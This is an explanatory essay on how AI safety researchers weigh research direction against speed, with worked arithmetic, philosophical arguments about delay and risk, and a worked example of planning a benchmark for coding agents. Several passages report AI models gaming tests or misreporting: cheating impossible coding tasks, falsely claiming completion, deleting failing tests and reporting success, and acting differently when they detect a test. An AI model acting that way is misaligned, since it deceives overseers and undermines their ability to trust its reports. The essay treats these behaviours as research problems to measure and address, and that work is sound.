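# Research direction and speed in AI safety: how to choose what to work on and how fast to go

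## What direction and speed mean in AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to prevent and limit harm from artificial intelligence. Anyone who does or funds this work has to decide what to aim at and how fast to go. Suppose two researchers each run an experiment a week and publish four papers a year. One studies how to detect whether an AI system behaves differently when it is being tested, and developers use her methods to catch a dangerous system they would otherwise have released. The other spends the same years refining a benchmark that no developer consults and that has no bearing on any serious harm. Both researchers produce the same amount of work, but only the first has lowered the risk.

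The two researchers differ in direction, which is what a piece of work aims at. A direction is good if success at it would reduce the risk from advanced AI. They are equal in speed, which is how much competent work a person or team gets done per unit of time, whatever the aim. Magnitude is the total size of an effort's effect, good or bad. It depends on speed, but also on the years people put in, the number of people and how far the results spread. A slow team whose method every large developer adopts can therefore have a far larger effect than a fast team whose work nobody reads.

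### Safety, alignment, capabilities and timelines

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent and reduce harm over the whole life of an AI system, through technical controls, company procedures and public standards. It uses "AI alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under attack or in conditions unlike those of their training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. By that definition, a perfectly obedient system can be unsafe, because it may obey someone who wants to build a weapon.

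Capabilities are the things an AI system can do, such as writing software or proving theorems, and capabilities research aims to extend them. Timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which a system matches people across most intellectual work.

The field already contains many directions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom, who argued that the best and worst outcomes of superintelligence lie so far apart that alignment research has to come beforehand, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and lead to human extinction. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these worries into five technical problems:

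- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot easily check;
- safe exploration;
- robustness when conditions change.

Later work focused on alignment, control (constraining a system's harmful behaviour) and interpretability (examining the inner workings of an opaque model). A newcomer can work quickly and competently in any of these areas and still not know which to choose.

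### Where the framing comes from

The worry about direction is older than AI safety. In his lecture *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming described asking colleagues at Bell Labs why they were working on things that they did not think were important or likely to lead to anything important. Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator and co-chairman of OpenAI, made a similar point in *Productivity* (2018). Small gains in output compound over a career, he wrote, but "It doesn't matter how fast you move if it's in a worthless direction." He recommended simple written lists, good sleep and a willingness to decline commitments, but he treated their value as dependent on having a worthwhile goal and ranked the choice of what to work on above every technique for getting it done.

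In Y Combinator's 2018 podcast interview *Sam Altman on Choosing Projects, Creating Value, and Finding Purpose*, Altman said that a number of people had told him the same sad story. They had believed for ten years that they were doing incredible work because they produced so much, but in retrospect it had all gone in the wrong direction. He also warned against the opposite fault, in which a young founder expects to solve the world's problems in three months and drops the project when that fails.

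In August 2020 Altman posted a thread of career advice on what he called the "vector theory of impact". A vector is a quantity with both a size and a direction, like a wind of 20 knots from the west. In the thread, the result of choosing a bad direction was waste.

In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Lukas Petersson brought the idea into AI safety as a formula, "Impact = Magnitude * Direction". Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, a Y Combinator startup that sells mainly to researchers. Direction is whether the work is net positive for the world, and magnitude is how influential it becomes. Direction can therefore be negative, meaning the work leaves the world worse off, whereas in Altman's 2018 advice the worst outcome was that the work came to nothing.

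Petersson thinks that most people attend too much to magnitude, since they hardly consider how much good their careers could do. But he also sees a group who care so much about direction that they neglect magnitude. Growth brings investors who want profit and new staff who may not share the mission, so a small project of unquestionable virtue is easier on the conscience, and he calls choosing it "the easy way out". His support for this is thin. He offers it as an "uninformed intuition" that the people with the biggest positive impact put magnitude first, and he asks readers for examples. (The people who did the most harm probably put magnitude first as well.)

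In March 2026, a series of posts for founders of AI safety projects proposed a different split: "Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness". Adoption is how much people engage with what the founder has built, as users, participants or readers. Effectiveness is the impact per unit of adoption. If 200 teams use a monitoring tool but none ever changes a decision because of it, adoption is high and effectiveness is zero. A tool with only three users has more impact if one of them holds back an unsafe release because of it.

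The two formulas separate different things. Petersson separates the size of an effect from whether it is good. The formula for founders separates adoption, which they can count, from effectiveness, which they can't, so effectiveness includes all of direction and part of magnitude. The founders' formula is true by definition, because effectiveness means impact per unit of adoption. It is useful as a checklist that reminds founders to look past user numbers, but not as a prediction. Altman's vector is the loosest of the three, more an image than a calculation.

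Neither equation has a separate term for speed. Petersson includes it in magnitude, and the founders' series includes it in execution, the work of building something before anyone can adopt it. Dan Luu points out in *Some reasons to work on productivity and velocity* that working faster does not stop anyone from working on the right thing.

### How a direction can be wrong

A project can have no effect on the risk because its researchers picked a problem with little influence on catastrophe, or picked an important problem but a solution that does not solve it. Interpretability research, for example, can be new and technically clever but give developers nothing to act on. John Wentworth's December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there than in the park where he lost them. Wentworth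 complains that alignment researchers similarly choose problems for being workable. Working faster on a project that has no effect on the risk only spends its money and staff time sooner.

Successful work on an important problem can also make little difference if someone else was about to do it. Its contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual. If another group would have published the same method six months later, the contribution is that people can use the method six months earlier. Those six months may matter a lot just before a dangerous release, but very little five years before one.

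Petersson relies on this point when he urges technical people to start companies instead of joining a large AI developer, where he thinks it is harder to build something that would not have existed without them. This is in tension with his argument that customers will pay to have safety problems solved once those problems hurt them. If customers are ready to pay, some other company would probably have offered a solution. A founder is likely to make more difference on problems that nobody will yet pay to solve, but those are bad problems for a startup.

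Finally, a research direction can be harmful. Safety research can make AI systems more powerful or bring them sooner, a side effect researchers call a capabilities externality. It can also give false reassurance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how undetected errors in research could add up to a convincing but mistaken safety assessment, leading a developer to deploy a misaligned system in good faith. Its main concern is research by AI agents, but it notes that human research contains undetected errors too. When a direction is harmful, a team that doubles its output may come close to doubling the damage.

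### Why the choice is harder than in business

A founder in an ordinary market can pick a bad direction and find out within weeks. Altman's method, in the 2018 interview, was to try many things as cheaply and quickly as possible, be honest about which were working, and cut the rest. This method depends on being able to tell that something works. Petersson's company abandoned its first idea and three weeks later had a new one that brought in revenue. That revenue shows that researchers want the product, but it gives almost no information about whether the product lowers the risk from advanced AI.

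Often there is no market to consult. Petersson concedes that it is very hard to know whether a safety startup has made something people want, because most of the problems it addresses are in the future. A would-be founder reports in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* that important safety work with a large enough market is not easy to find outside cybersecurity and evals (tests of what AI systems can do and tend to do). Asking experts is a poor substitute, because opinion on whether a given startup is net positive can reverse within a month.

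Scientists can manage without customers because experiments correct them. Capabilities researchers get very strong feedback of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues describe a loop in which these researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent signal in alignment would be whether a deployed system takes misaligned actions, but nobody can safely collect that signal by putting a very powerful system where it could do serious harm and watching. So alignment researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models.

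These proxies measure real behavior. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. A researcher could tell whether she had lowered these rates, but not whether the same training would work in a far more capable system, or whether it had only taught the model to cheat less visibly. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so the proxies may be getting worse.

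Errors of this kind are usually discovered eventually. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves were thought to need, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. That delay was harmless, but in alignment, researchers could first discover a mistake through the catastrophe it causes.

Navaie describes the difficulty as proving a negative. Alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, however hard anyone pushes it, while mainstream AI research shows that a system can do something. Passing a test 99.9% of the time is least informative about the remaining 0.1%. Aviation regulators face a similar burden and set a design target for catastrophic failure of less than one in a billion per flight-hour, but they have accident statistics and well-understood ways for an aircraft to fail,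 which alignment lacks. These points apply most strongly to catastrophic loss of control. Harms that are already happening, such as fraud and cyberattacks, provide cases to study, though systematic data is often poor.

Without results to guide her, a researcher might rely on the judgement of her field. That works best where the field has a paradigm, an agreed set of problems, methods and standards of success, and AI safety does not have one. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and speed up, but by the end of 2024 he called that hope "basically dead". This may be too pessimistic, since neural networks kept improving even though critics said the whole approach captured only the surface of language. However, capabilities researchers had benchmarks to settle that dispute, and alignment researchers lack such benchmarks.

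The disagreement extends to whether alignment is the right goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "human values" is too vague a target for alignment, that general guarantees are unavailable even for a clear target, and that individually well-aligned systems can still cause harm together. It concludes that money should go now into mitigating harm and making institutions more resilient. The case against guarantees seems stronger than the case for moving the money, because research that falls short of a guarantee can still lower the odds of disaster, and the paper accepts that alignment research has value. Still, showing that a project helps alignment is not enough to justify working on it.

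Independent checking of individual results is scarce as well. Navaie coded ten alignment papers for a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test (a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave) of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. The measure is also harsh on new papers, which others have had little time to replicate, although an outside audit is possible before publication.

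Researchers also have to choose a direction without knowing how much time they have. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A ten-year programme of basic theory might be an excellent choice if progress stalls but worthless if it accelerates. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Researchers face much the same dilemma. Petersson resolves it by acting as if AGI will arrive within five years, though he admits that he may believe this because he wants to be someone who believes it.

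Belief in a near deadline can also weaken the checks that remain. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Traditional peer review takes even longer, and safety researchers have built their own channels for sharing results outside it. They learn of one another's work sooner through these channels, but fewer people outside the field get the chance to tell them that their work is going in the wrong direction.

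## How direction and speed combine

Altman's picture of a career as a vector comes with some arithmetic. Suppose that the goal, less risk from advanced AI, lies due north. Someone who walks ten kilometres north-east ends up about seven kilometres further north, and someone who walks ten kilometres east gets no further north at all. Northward progress equals the length of the walk multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the route and north. Mathematicians call this a projection, and for research it gives a more exact version of Petersson's formula:

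impact = magnitude × cos(angle to the goal)

With invented magnitudes of 10 and 20, the results are:

| Angle to the goal | Cosine | Impact at magnitude 10 | Impact at magnitude 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −5 | −10 |

Extra speed helps a team whose direction is 60 degrees away from the goal, makes no difference at 90 degrees, and adds to the damage at 120. The team at 60 degrees also needs twice the speed to make as much progress as one that aims straight at the goal.

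How much a team gains from better aim depends on how far off it is. A team that is 20 degrees off loses only 6% of its effect, so it would gain more by working 10% faster than by perfecting its aim. A team that is 85 degrees off keeps less than 9% of its effect, and correcting its aim by five degrees would double that. Advice to think harder about direction therefore helps most for people whose work is nearly irrelevant to the risk. But nobody can measure the angle, and a researcher who is 85 degrees off may well believe she is only 20 degrees off.

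One reader replied to Petersson that impact belongs in a space with more than one dimension. More dimensions make aim matter more. On a flat map, someone who sets off at random has a one in three chance of heading within 60 degrees of north. In 100 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at a right angle to the goal, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.1 or -0.1. Research projects differ in the threat they address, the systems they study, the people who could use the results and much else, so a project chosen without thinking about risk will probably have almost no effect on it. Researchers don't choose at random, but what interests them or attracts funding may have little to do with the risk.

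### Steps that cancel out

Most research careers consist of many projects, which can point in different directions. Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, compared a scientist without a steady goal to a drunken sailor who takes each step in a random direction. The steps tend to cancel, so after n steps the sailor's expected distance from the start is proportional to the square root of n. A scientist with what Hamming calls a vision of excellence tends to step in the same direction each time, and covers a distance proportional to n.

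The square root is easiest to see on a line, where each step is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The square of the total after n steps is the sum of the squared steps plus the products of different steps. Each squared step is 1, so the squares add up to n. The products are as often −1 as +1, so they average out to zero. The average squared distance is therefore n, and a typical distance is √n.

Even a slight bias toward going forward helps the sailor do much better. If 55% of the steps go forward and 45% go back, the sailor advances an average of 0.1 steps for each step taken.

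| Steps | Typical distance, random steps | Average progress, 55/45 steps | Progress, all steps aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Comparing 32 with 100 understates the difference, because the random walker is as likely to be 32 steps behind the start as 32 steps ahead. His average progress is zero. The walker with a 55/45 bias ends up behind the start less than one time in a thousand. She also gains more from speed. If both take 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, her average progress doubles, while his typical distance from the start grows by only about 40% and his average progress stays at zero.

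Spending time on direction therefore seems to sacrifice little progress. Hamming spent a tenth of his working time thinking about where computing was heading. In the model, that leaves him 900 of 1,000 steps. If the thinking raises his chance of stepping forward from 50% to 55%, he ends up 90 steps ahead on average, compared with zero for 1,000 random steps.

However, a small bias takes a long time to show. After 100 steps the 55/45 walker is 10 ahead on average, but with a standard deviation of about 10, and about one time in seven she is still behind the start. If a step is a month-long project, 100 steps take more than eight years. Someone who shares Petersson's working assumption of AGI within five years has about 60 steps, for an average gain of 6 and a standard deviation of nearly 8. She would need a much stronger bias to rely on it, or a few projects that each move her much further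 than one step.

In Hamming's model, a researcher can also get far by being steady, even if her direction is wrong. Suppose she picks forward or back by a coin toss and sticks with each choice for 50 steps. After 1,000 steps she is typically about 224 steps from where she started, seven times as far as the sailor. From the outside, her career would look like one with a vision, but she is as likely to have gone backwards as forwards.

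### When the sign is uncertain

These walkers at least know which way is north. A safety researcher may not know whether her project will reduce the risk or add to it. A published method for detecting dangerous capabilities, for example, could help a developer hold back an unsafe system or help someone else build one. Suppose that a project has an effect of +m with probability p and −m otherwise. Its expected value, the average over many such projects, is

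pm − (1 − p)m = m(2p − 1)

The table takes m as 100, again an invented number, and then doubles it.

| Chance that the effect is good (p) | Expected value at m = 100 | Expected value at m = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −10 | −20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 160 |

Raising p from 0.51 to 0.60 multiplies the expected value by ten, while doubling the speed only doubles it. If p is below 0.5, working faster increases the expected harm. Improving direction matters less as confidence grows. From p = 0.75, even complete certainty would only double the expected value, so above that point doubling the speed adds more than any improvement in direction could. A team with good reasons to think its work helps should therefore mostly do the work rather than keep reconsidering its direction.

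Because p is a degree of belief, an honest check can lower it as well as raise it, and the possible results must average out to what the researcher already believes. The table therefore doesn't show that an investigation turns 0.51 into 0.60. Suppose a check is equally likely to move her from 0.51 to 0.60 or to 0.42. The check helps only if she would drop the project when p falls. In that case, she either goes ahead with an expected value of 20 or stops at zero, for an average of 10. That is five times the original 2, so the check would still be worthwhile if it used up half of the time available for the work.

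The formula also assumes that the harm would be as large as the benefit. If the benefit is b and the harm is h, the project breaks even at p = h/(b + h). When the harm is three times the benefit, p must exceed 0.75 for the project to be worth doing. The threshold falls below one half if people can spot and reverse the harm early.

### Objections to the multiplication

One reader of Petersson's post suggested that most directions could be net negative, so that finding a positive one takes real effort. A founder who selects projects only for their size might then be working with p = 0.4, and would do more damage the more she succeeded. This contradicts the geometry above, in which a random direction is nearly harmless. Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether anything pushes ambitious AI projects towards harm. Commercial incentives might, since customers and investors pay more readily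 for capability than for caution, but nobody has counted how many such projects are harmful.

Another reply, based on Goodhart's law, was that pushing hard can spoil a direction that began well. Under this law, a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. Suppose that a test for deceptive behaviour is informative while a few researchers use it to study models. If every developer makes it a condition of release, they will start training models to pass, and a pass will be less informative. In the three models above, more magnitude in a good direction is always better. Accounting for this problem requires a curve, such as impact = m − m²/100. Impact then rises to 25 at a magnitude of 50, falls back to zero at 100, and is −24 at 120. The coefficients are invented, and a real team would not know where its own curve turns down, so it would have to keep checking its direction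 as it grew.

Another problem with Petersson's intuition that the people with the biggest positive impact put magnitude first is that it selects on the outcome. Imagine 1,000 bold people whose work has a magnitude of 10 and 1,000 cautious people whose work has a magnitude of 1, with a coin toss deciding whether each person does good or harm. The people who do the most good will be about 500 of the bold ones, so anyone who studied only great benefactors would conclude that boldness leads to doing more good. But the 500 or so people who do the most harm are also bold, and the average effect is about zero for both the bold and the cautious. Petersson's observation may be accurate, but it gives no reason to expect that a given person will do more good by becoming bolder.

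### Luu's case for speed

The programmer Dan Luu, however, makes a case for working on speed. In *Some reasons to work on productivity and velocity*, he accepts that picking the right problem can bring unbounded gains, larger than those from better execution. But each multiplies the value of the other, and execution is much easier to improve. Most people have never seriously tried to get faster at the things they do often, so they still have easy gains to make, whereas it is hard to become a person with better ideas. Working fast also helps with direction, because someone who can try out and discard ideas quickly will find the right problem sooner.

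His main example is a project to measure the health of his employer's computers. It found that a decent fraction of them were corrupting data or had a fault that would make their slowest responses more than a hundred times slower, and the company set up a new team to deal with it. He spent a few weeks on dead ends before he found a method that worked, and he suspects that at a normal pace he would have given up after a quarter or two. He thinks the number of plausible dead ends probably helps explain why the problem had stayed open for years.

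Luu applies the same reasoning to ideas that are unlikely to succeed. He can write an influential internal document in a day, so an idea with a 5% chance of success takes him about 20 days of writing per success. Half of that time is typing, at 110 words a minute. At 40 words a minute, the writing would take 1.875 times as long, or nearly 40 days per success. He guesses that if he had not sped up the rest of his writing either, he would be ten times slower, at about 200 days per success, and would probably not write such documents at all.

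Luck can move results far from these averages. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty attempts still leave a 36% chance of no success, and reaching a 90% chance of at least one takes 45 attempts. Those 45 attempts take two months of work at a day each but nearly two years at ten days each, and most people would lose confidence or funding before then.

Luu also thinks speed changes which projects people attempt. He quotes another programmer, Fabian Giesen, on what happens as each trial takes longer. When a result appears within a fraction of a second, people try anything. At a few seconds, they start asking whether a run will teach them something. At several minutes or hours, they plan, take notes and switch to other tasks, which makes mistakes more common and more serious. Beyond that, they need meetings to approve the budget. The reverse happened with one of Luu's own projects.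 Everyone agreed it was important, but every proposal needed a team for several planning cycles, until it turned out that one programmer could build a basic version in a day without anyone's permission.

A common objection is that speed at a task hardly matters if the task takes up little of the day. Luu replies that people misjudge where their time goes unless they measure it, and that someone who gets faster at a task often has good reason to do more of it. The evidence here is one programmer's account of his own work, including his guesses about what he would have done at a slower pace, but the arithmetic of repeated trials doesn't depend on his memory.

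This does depend on being able to tell whether a trial succeeded. Luu could see whether a document led to a new team, and whether a machine was corrupting data. Suppose instead that 5% of a researcher's ideas are good, and that her test passes every good idea but also one in five bad ones. Twenty trials give her on average one real success and 3.8 false ones, so about four in five of the ideas that pass are bad. If she works ten times as fast, she gets ten real successes and 38 false ones in the same time, and the proportion that are bad stays the same. A better test would help her more. If it passed only one in fifty bad ideas, nearly three-quarters of the ideas that passed would be good. In alignment research, where scientists have to rely on proxies, a fast researcher may gain more from improving the proxy than from running it more often.

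Luu also lost little when he failed. A document that nobody acts on wastes a day but does no damage. A failed safety experiment can advance capabilities as a side effect or give false reassurance, and ten such failures are worse than one. His case for speed is strongest where trials are informative and harmless, because there speed improves direction. Elsewhere, speed mostly takes researchers further in the direction they were already going.

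### Delay and risk for a whole civilisation

Philosophers have asked the same question about humanity's speed. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparently overwhelming case for hurrying. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling it would then forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. If advanced computers could run human minds, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

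Bostrom then compares delay with existential risk, the risk of an event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anyone's actions could plausibly delay settling them by years or decades. If a good future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and one extra percentage point of existential risk loses the same amount in expectation. Bostrom therefore concludes that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, almost any change in humanity's chance of success matters more than the change in how soon it succeeds.

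That exchange rate depends on counting future lives as much as present ones. If we discounted future wellbeing by 3% a year, and survival were otherwise nearly certain, a four-month delay would lose as much value as an extra percentage point of risk. The population estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the comparison, because they scale both sides equally. The comparison is much more sensitive to how long the future lasts and how heavily we discount it.

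Bostrom also noted an exception in 2003. On a person-affecting view, which gives weight mainly to people who exist or will come to exist anyway, people now alive need to survive to enjoy advanced technology, not just humanity as a whole, and delay lets more of them die of old age. Bostrom (2026) returns to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it held their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

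A launch can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. For many settings, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If this is right, the value of safety research depends heavily on its speed during a short period, which gives researchers a reason to choose directions that can produce results before that period ends.

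In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and argues that such a gamble should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concedes that the person-affecting stance is not the right one all things considered, but defends studying it as one part of a more complicated ethics. That seems fair as philosophy, but if the stance is only one part of ethics, the 97% figure cannot serve as an acceptable level of risk. It is only the break-even point for average remaining lifespan under one set of assumptions.

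### Whether faster progress is good at all

Bostrom's 2003 argument treats faster progress as good but less important than safety. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, doubts that faster progress is good. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines a burst of progress that leaves science, technology, the economy and moral norms all one year ahead of where they would have been. The value of this advance depends on what eventually ends humanity, even though it looks like a permanent gain if quality of life generally rises over time.

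Suppose, for example, that humanity has five periods left, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. A burst of progress lets people skip the first period. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, they live through 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If instead they destroy themselves with a technology that they will invent at the end of the period of quality 5, they live through 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. The total falls because the catastrophe also arrives one period earlier, so no later period replaces the one they skipped.

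Economists would call the asteroid's date exogenous, meaning that progress doesn't affect it, and the date of the self-inflicted catastrophe endogenous. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing that progress is bad. He also gives an argument that its defenders could use. A burst of progress always removes a period at the present quality of life, and if the end date is fixed, it adds an equally long period at the final quality. So if life in the final years will be ten times as good as it is now, a 10% chance of a fixed end date is enough for the burst to break even.

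Some readers of the essay questioned the premise that the present is worth keeping. They argued that if the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, skipping a year of the present is a gain, provided that progress will end factory farming. Ord agreed that this could be correct, though it is far from the usual argument for progress. Others argued that a society that stops advancing starts to decline and becomes more exposed to disasters of every kind. That supports progress over stagnation, but doesn't show that progress should be faster than it is now.

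The most useful reply for anyone choosing a project is that people can only speed up particular things, not all of civilisation at once. Ord calls this differential progress, and it changes where humanity is going as well as when it gets there. He adds that if speeding up everything would be bad, but speeding up some parts would be good, then speeding up the remaining parts is probably worse than speeding up everything. A safety project that advances capabilities as much as safety mostly makes the same outcome arrive sooner. It does more good if the safety work is ready before the systems that need it.

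*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster development usually makes long-term survival more likely. In its model, the chance of catastrophe per year, or hazard rate, depends on the level of technology. The probability of surviving for good is e⁻ˣ, where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Faster development lowers X because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. As a hypothetical example, a dangerous period of 50 years with a hazard rate of 1% a year gives X = 0.5 and a 61% chance of survival. At double speed, the period lasts 25 years and the chance is 78%.

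This works only if the world becomes safe enough in the end. If it doesn't, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason for hope. Richer societies have more to lose and can more easily afford safety, so risk may rise and then fall as technology advances. The later version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high.

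Carl Shulman mainly criticised an earlier version for treating risk policy as a single global decision that maximises utility, and a commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* repeats the criticism. Competing AI developers are far from deciding this way. Another commenter, under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspects that the argument for hurrying through the dangerous period fails if the peak of risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. This objection works if people can use the time before the peak to lower it, which is what most AI safety researchers are trying to do. A high peak alone doesn't refute the model, because halving the time spent there still lowers the total risk. The model is also less useful for risks that come from the act of inventing something. If each dangerous invention carries the same one-off chance of disaster whenever it happens,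 bringing them all forward leaves the total risk unchanged.

The main result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is a technology index A multiplied by a safety factor. The safety factor shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² however fast A grows, and A grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. If k = 0, dangerous technology does not advance, X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If k = 0.5, the chance is 14%. If k is 1 or more, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. In this model, an AI developer who improves capabilities raises k, and a safety researcher can help only by making the safety factor shrink faster.

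## Judging a research direction before results exist

A safety researcher has to choose a project before she can see whether it makes anyone safer. No method predicts this reliably, but she can write down how the project would reduce risk, look for the step most likely to fail, and show the plan to people who know enough to object.

Suppose a team wants to build a new safety benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to test whether coding agents hide their failures. Coding agents are AI systems that can edit files and run programs rather than only answer questions. An agent that cannot fix a program might delete the failing test and then report success.

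### Working backwards from the outcome

The team starts by naming the outcome it wants, such as a developer repairing or holding back an agent that would otherwise have concealed errors in important work. "A widely used benchmark" is not an adequate outcome, because a benchmark could be widely used without making anyone safer.

The team then asks what would have to happen just before that, and repeats the question until it reaches something it can do itself. For a developer to hold back an agent, a bad score would have to change its release decision, and before that the developer would have to run the benchmark. The score would be worth acting on only if agents that hide failures in the benchmark also hide them in real use. The team would also have to build a benchmark that works. This chain of steps is the project's theory of change. A researcher who starts from something she already wants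 to build can nearly always imagine some path to lower risk, but working backwards from the outcome may lead her to a different project.

To find the weakest link, the team can guess how likely each step is if the steps before it succeed. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The team builds a working benchmark | 0.9 |
| Scores predict what agents do in real use | 0.3 |
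| Developers run the benchmark before release | 0.5 |
| A bad score changes a release decision | 0.2 |

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the project a 2.7% chance of reaching its outcome. Flawless construction would raise that to 3%, while doubling the chance that a bad score changes a decision would raise it to 5.4%. A team of programmers will be tempted to spend nearly all its time on construction anyway, because that is what it does well. Before writing any tasks, it could instead ask developers what result would make them delay a release. The 2.7% figure is not very reliable, since the chain leaves out other routes to the outcome, such as a regulator who acts on the scores. The numbers are more useful for comparing the steps.

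Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents on several benchmarks recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. Asking an agent whether it is wrong to hide a failure would therefore tell the team little about whether it hides failures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model. Such short tests would miss a coding agent that starts hiding failures only after hours of work.

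Next, the team asks what would happen without its benchmark. Another group may be about to release a similar one, or developers may already have better tests of their own. Agents might also hide fewer failures because they become more capable and fail less often. The scores would then improve even if nobody worked on concealment.

Finally, the team asks informed critics for specific reasons the project would fail. It can ask them to imagine that two years have passed and the benchmark has made no difference, and then to explain why. This is more useful than asking what they think of the project, which tends to produce polite encouragement. Someone who works for a developer might answer that her company would ignore a public benchmark because agents may have seen the tasks in training. The team could then keep some tasks private. A critic who only says that the area is crowded has given the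 team nothing to fix. Experts can often see why a particular project won't work even when they can't agree on what would. Where they disagree, the team has to compare their reasons instead of counting votes. It should also ask them separately whether the benchmark could do harm.

### Hidden failure

The reasons for failure range from choosing the wrong problem, to choosing the wrong solution, to poor execution. The problem would be wrong if agents that hide small coding failures turned out to have little to do with any catastrophe. The solution would be wrong if concealment mattered a great deal, but developers responded to the benchmark by training agents to be honest only on its tasks. Poor execution would include tasks that crash or instructions that nobody can follow.

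Poor execution usually lowers user numbers. Few people keep using software that crashes, and the team can fix it and watch the numbers recover. A scoring bug that makes every agent look safer might attract users, though. Choosing the wrong problem or solution may not lower user numbers at all. Researchers may cite a benchmark because earlier papers did, developers may publish their scores because good scores are good publicity, and funders may renew the grant because the benchmark is widely cited.

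Hidden failure occurs when a project has users, citations or funding but does not reduce risk, and its team does not notice. The users of a safety benchmark are researchers and developers, but the people it should protect are mostly members of the public, who can't tell whether it works and aren't customers who could stop using it. To detect hidden failure, the team has to collect evidence about the later steps in its theory of change, such as by asking developers to name a decision that the benchmark changed.

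### Asking what the important problems are

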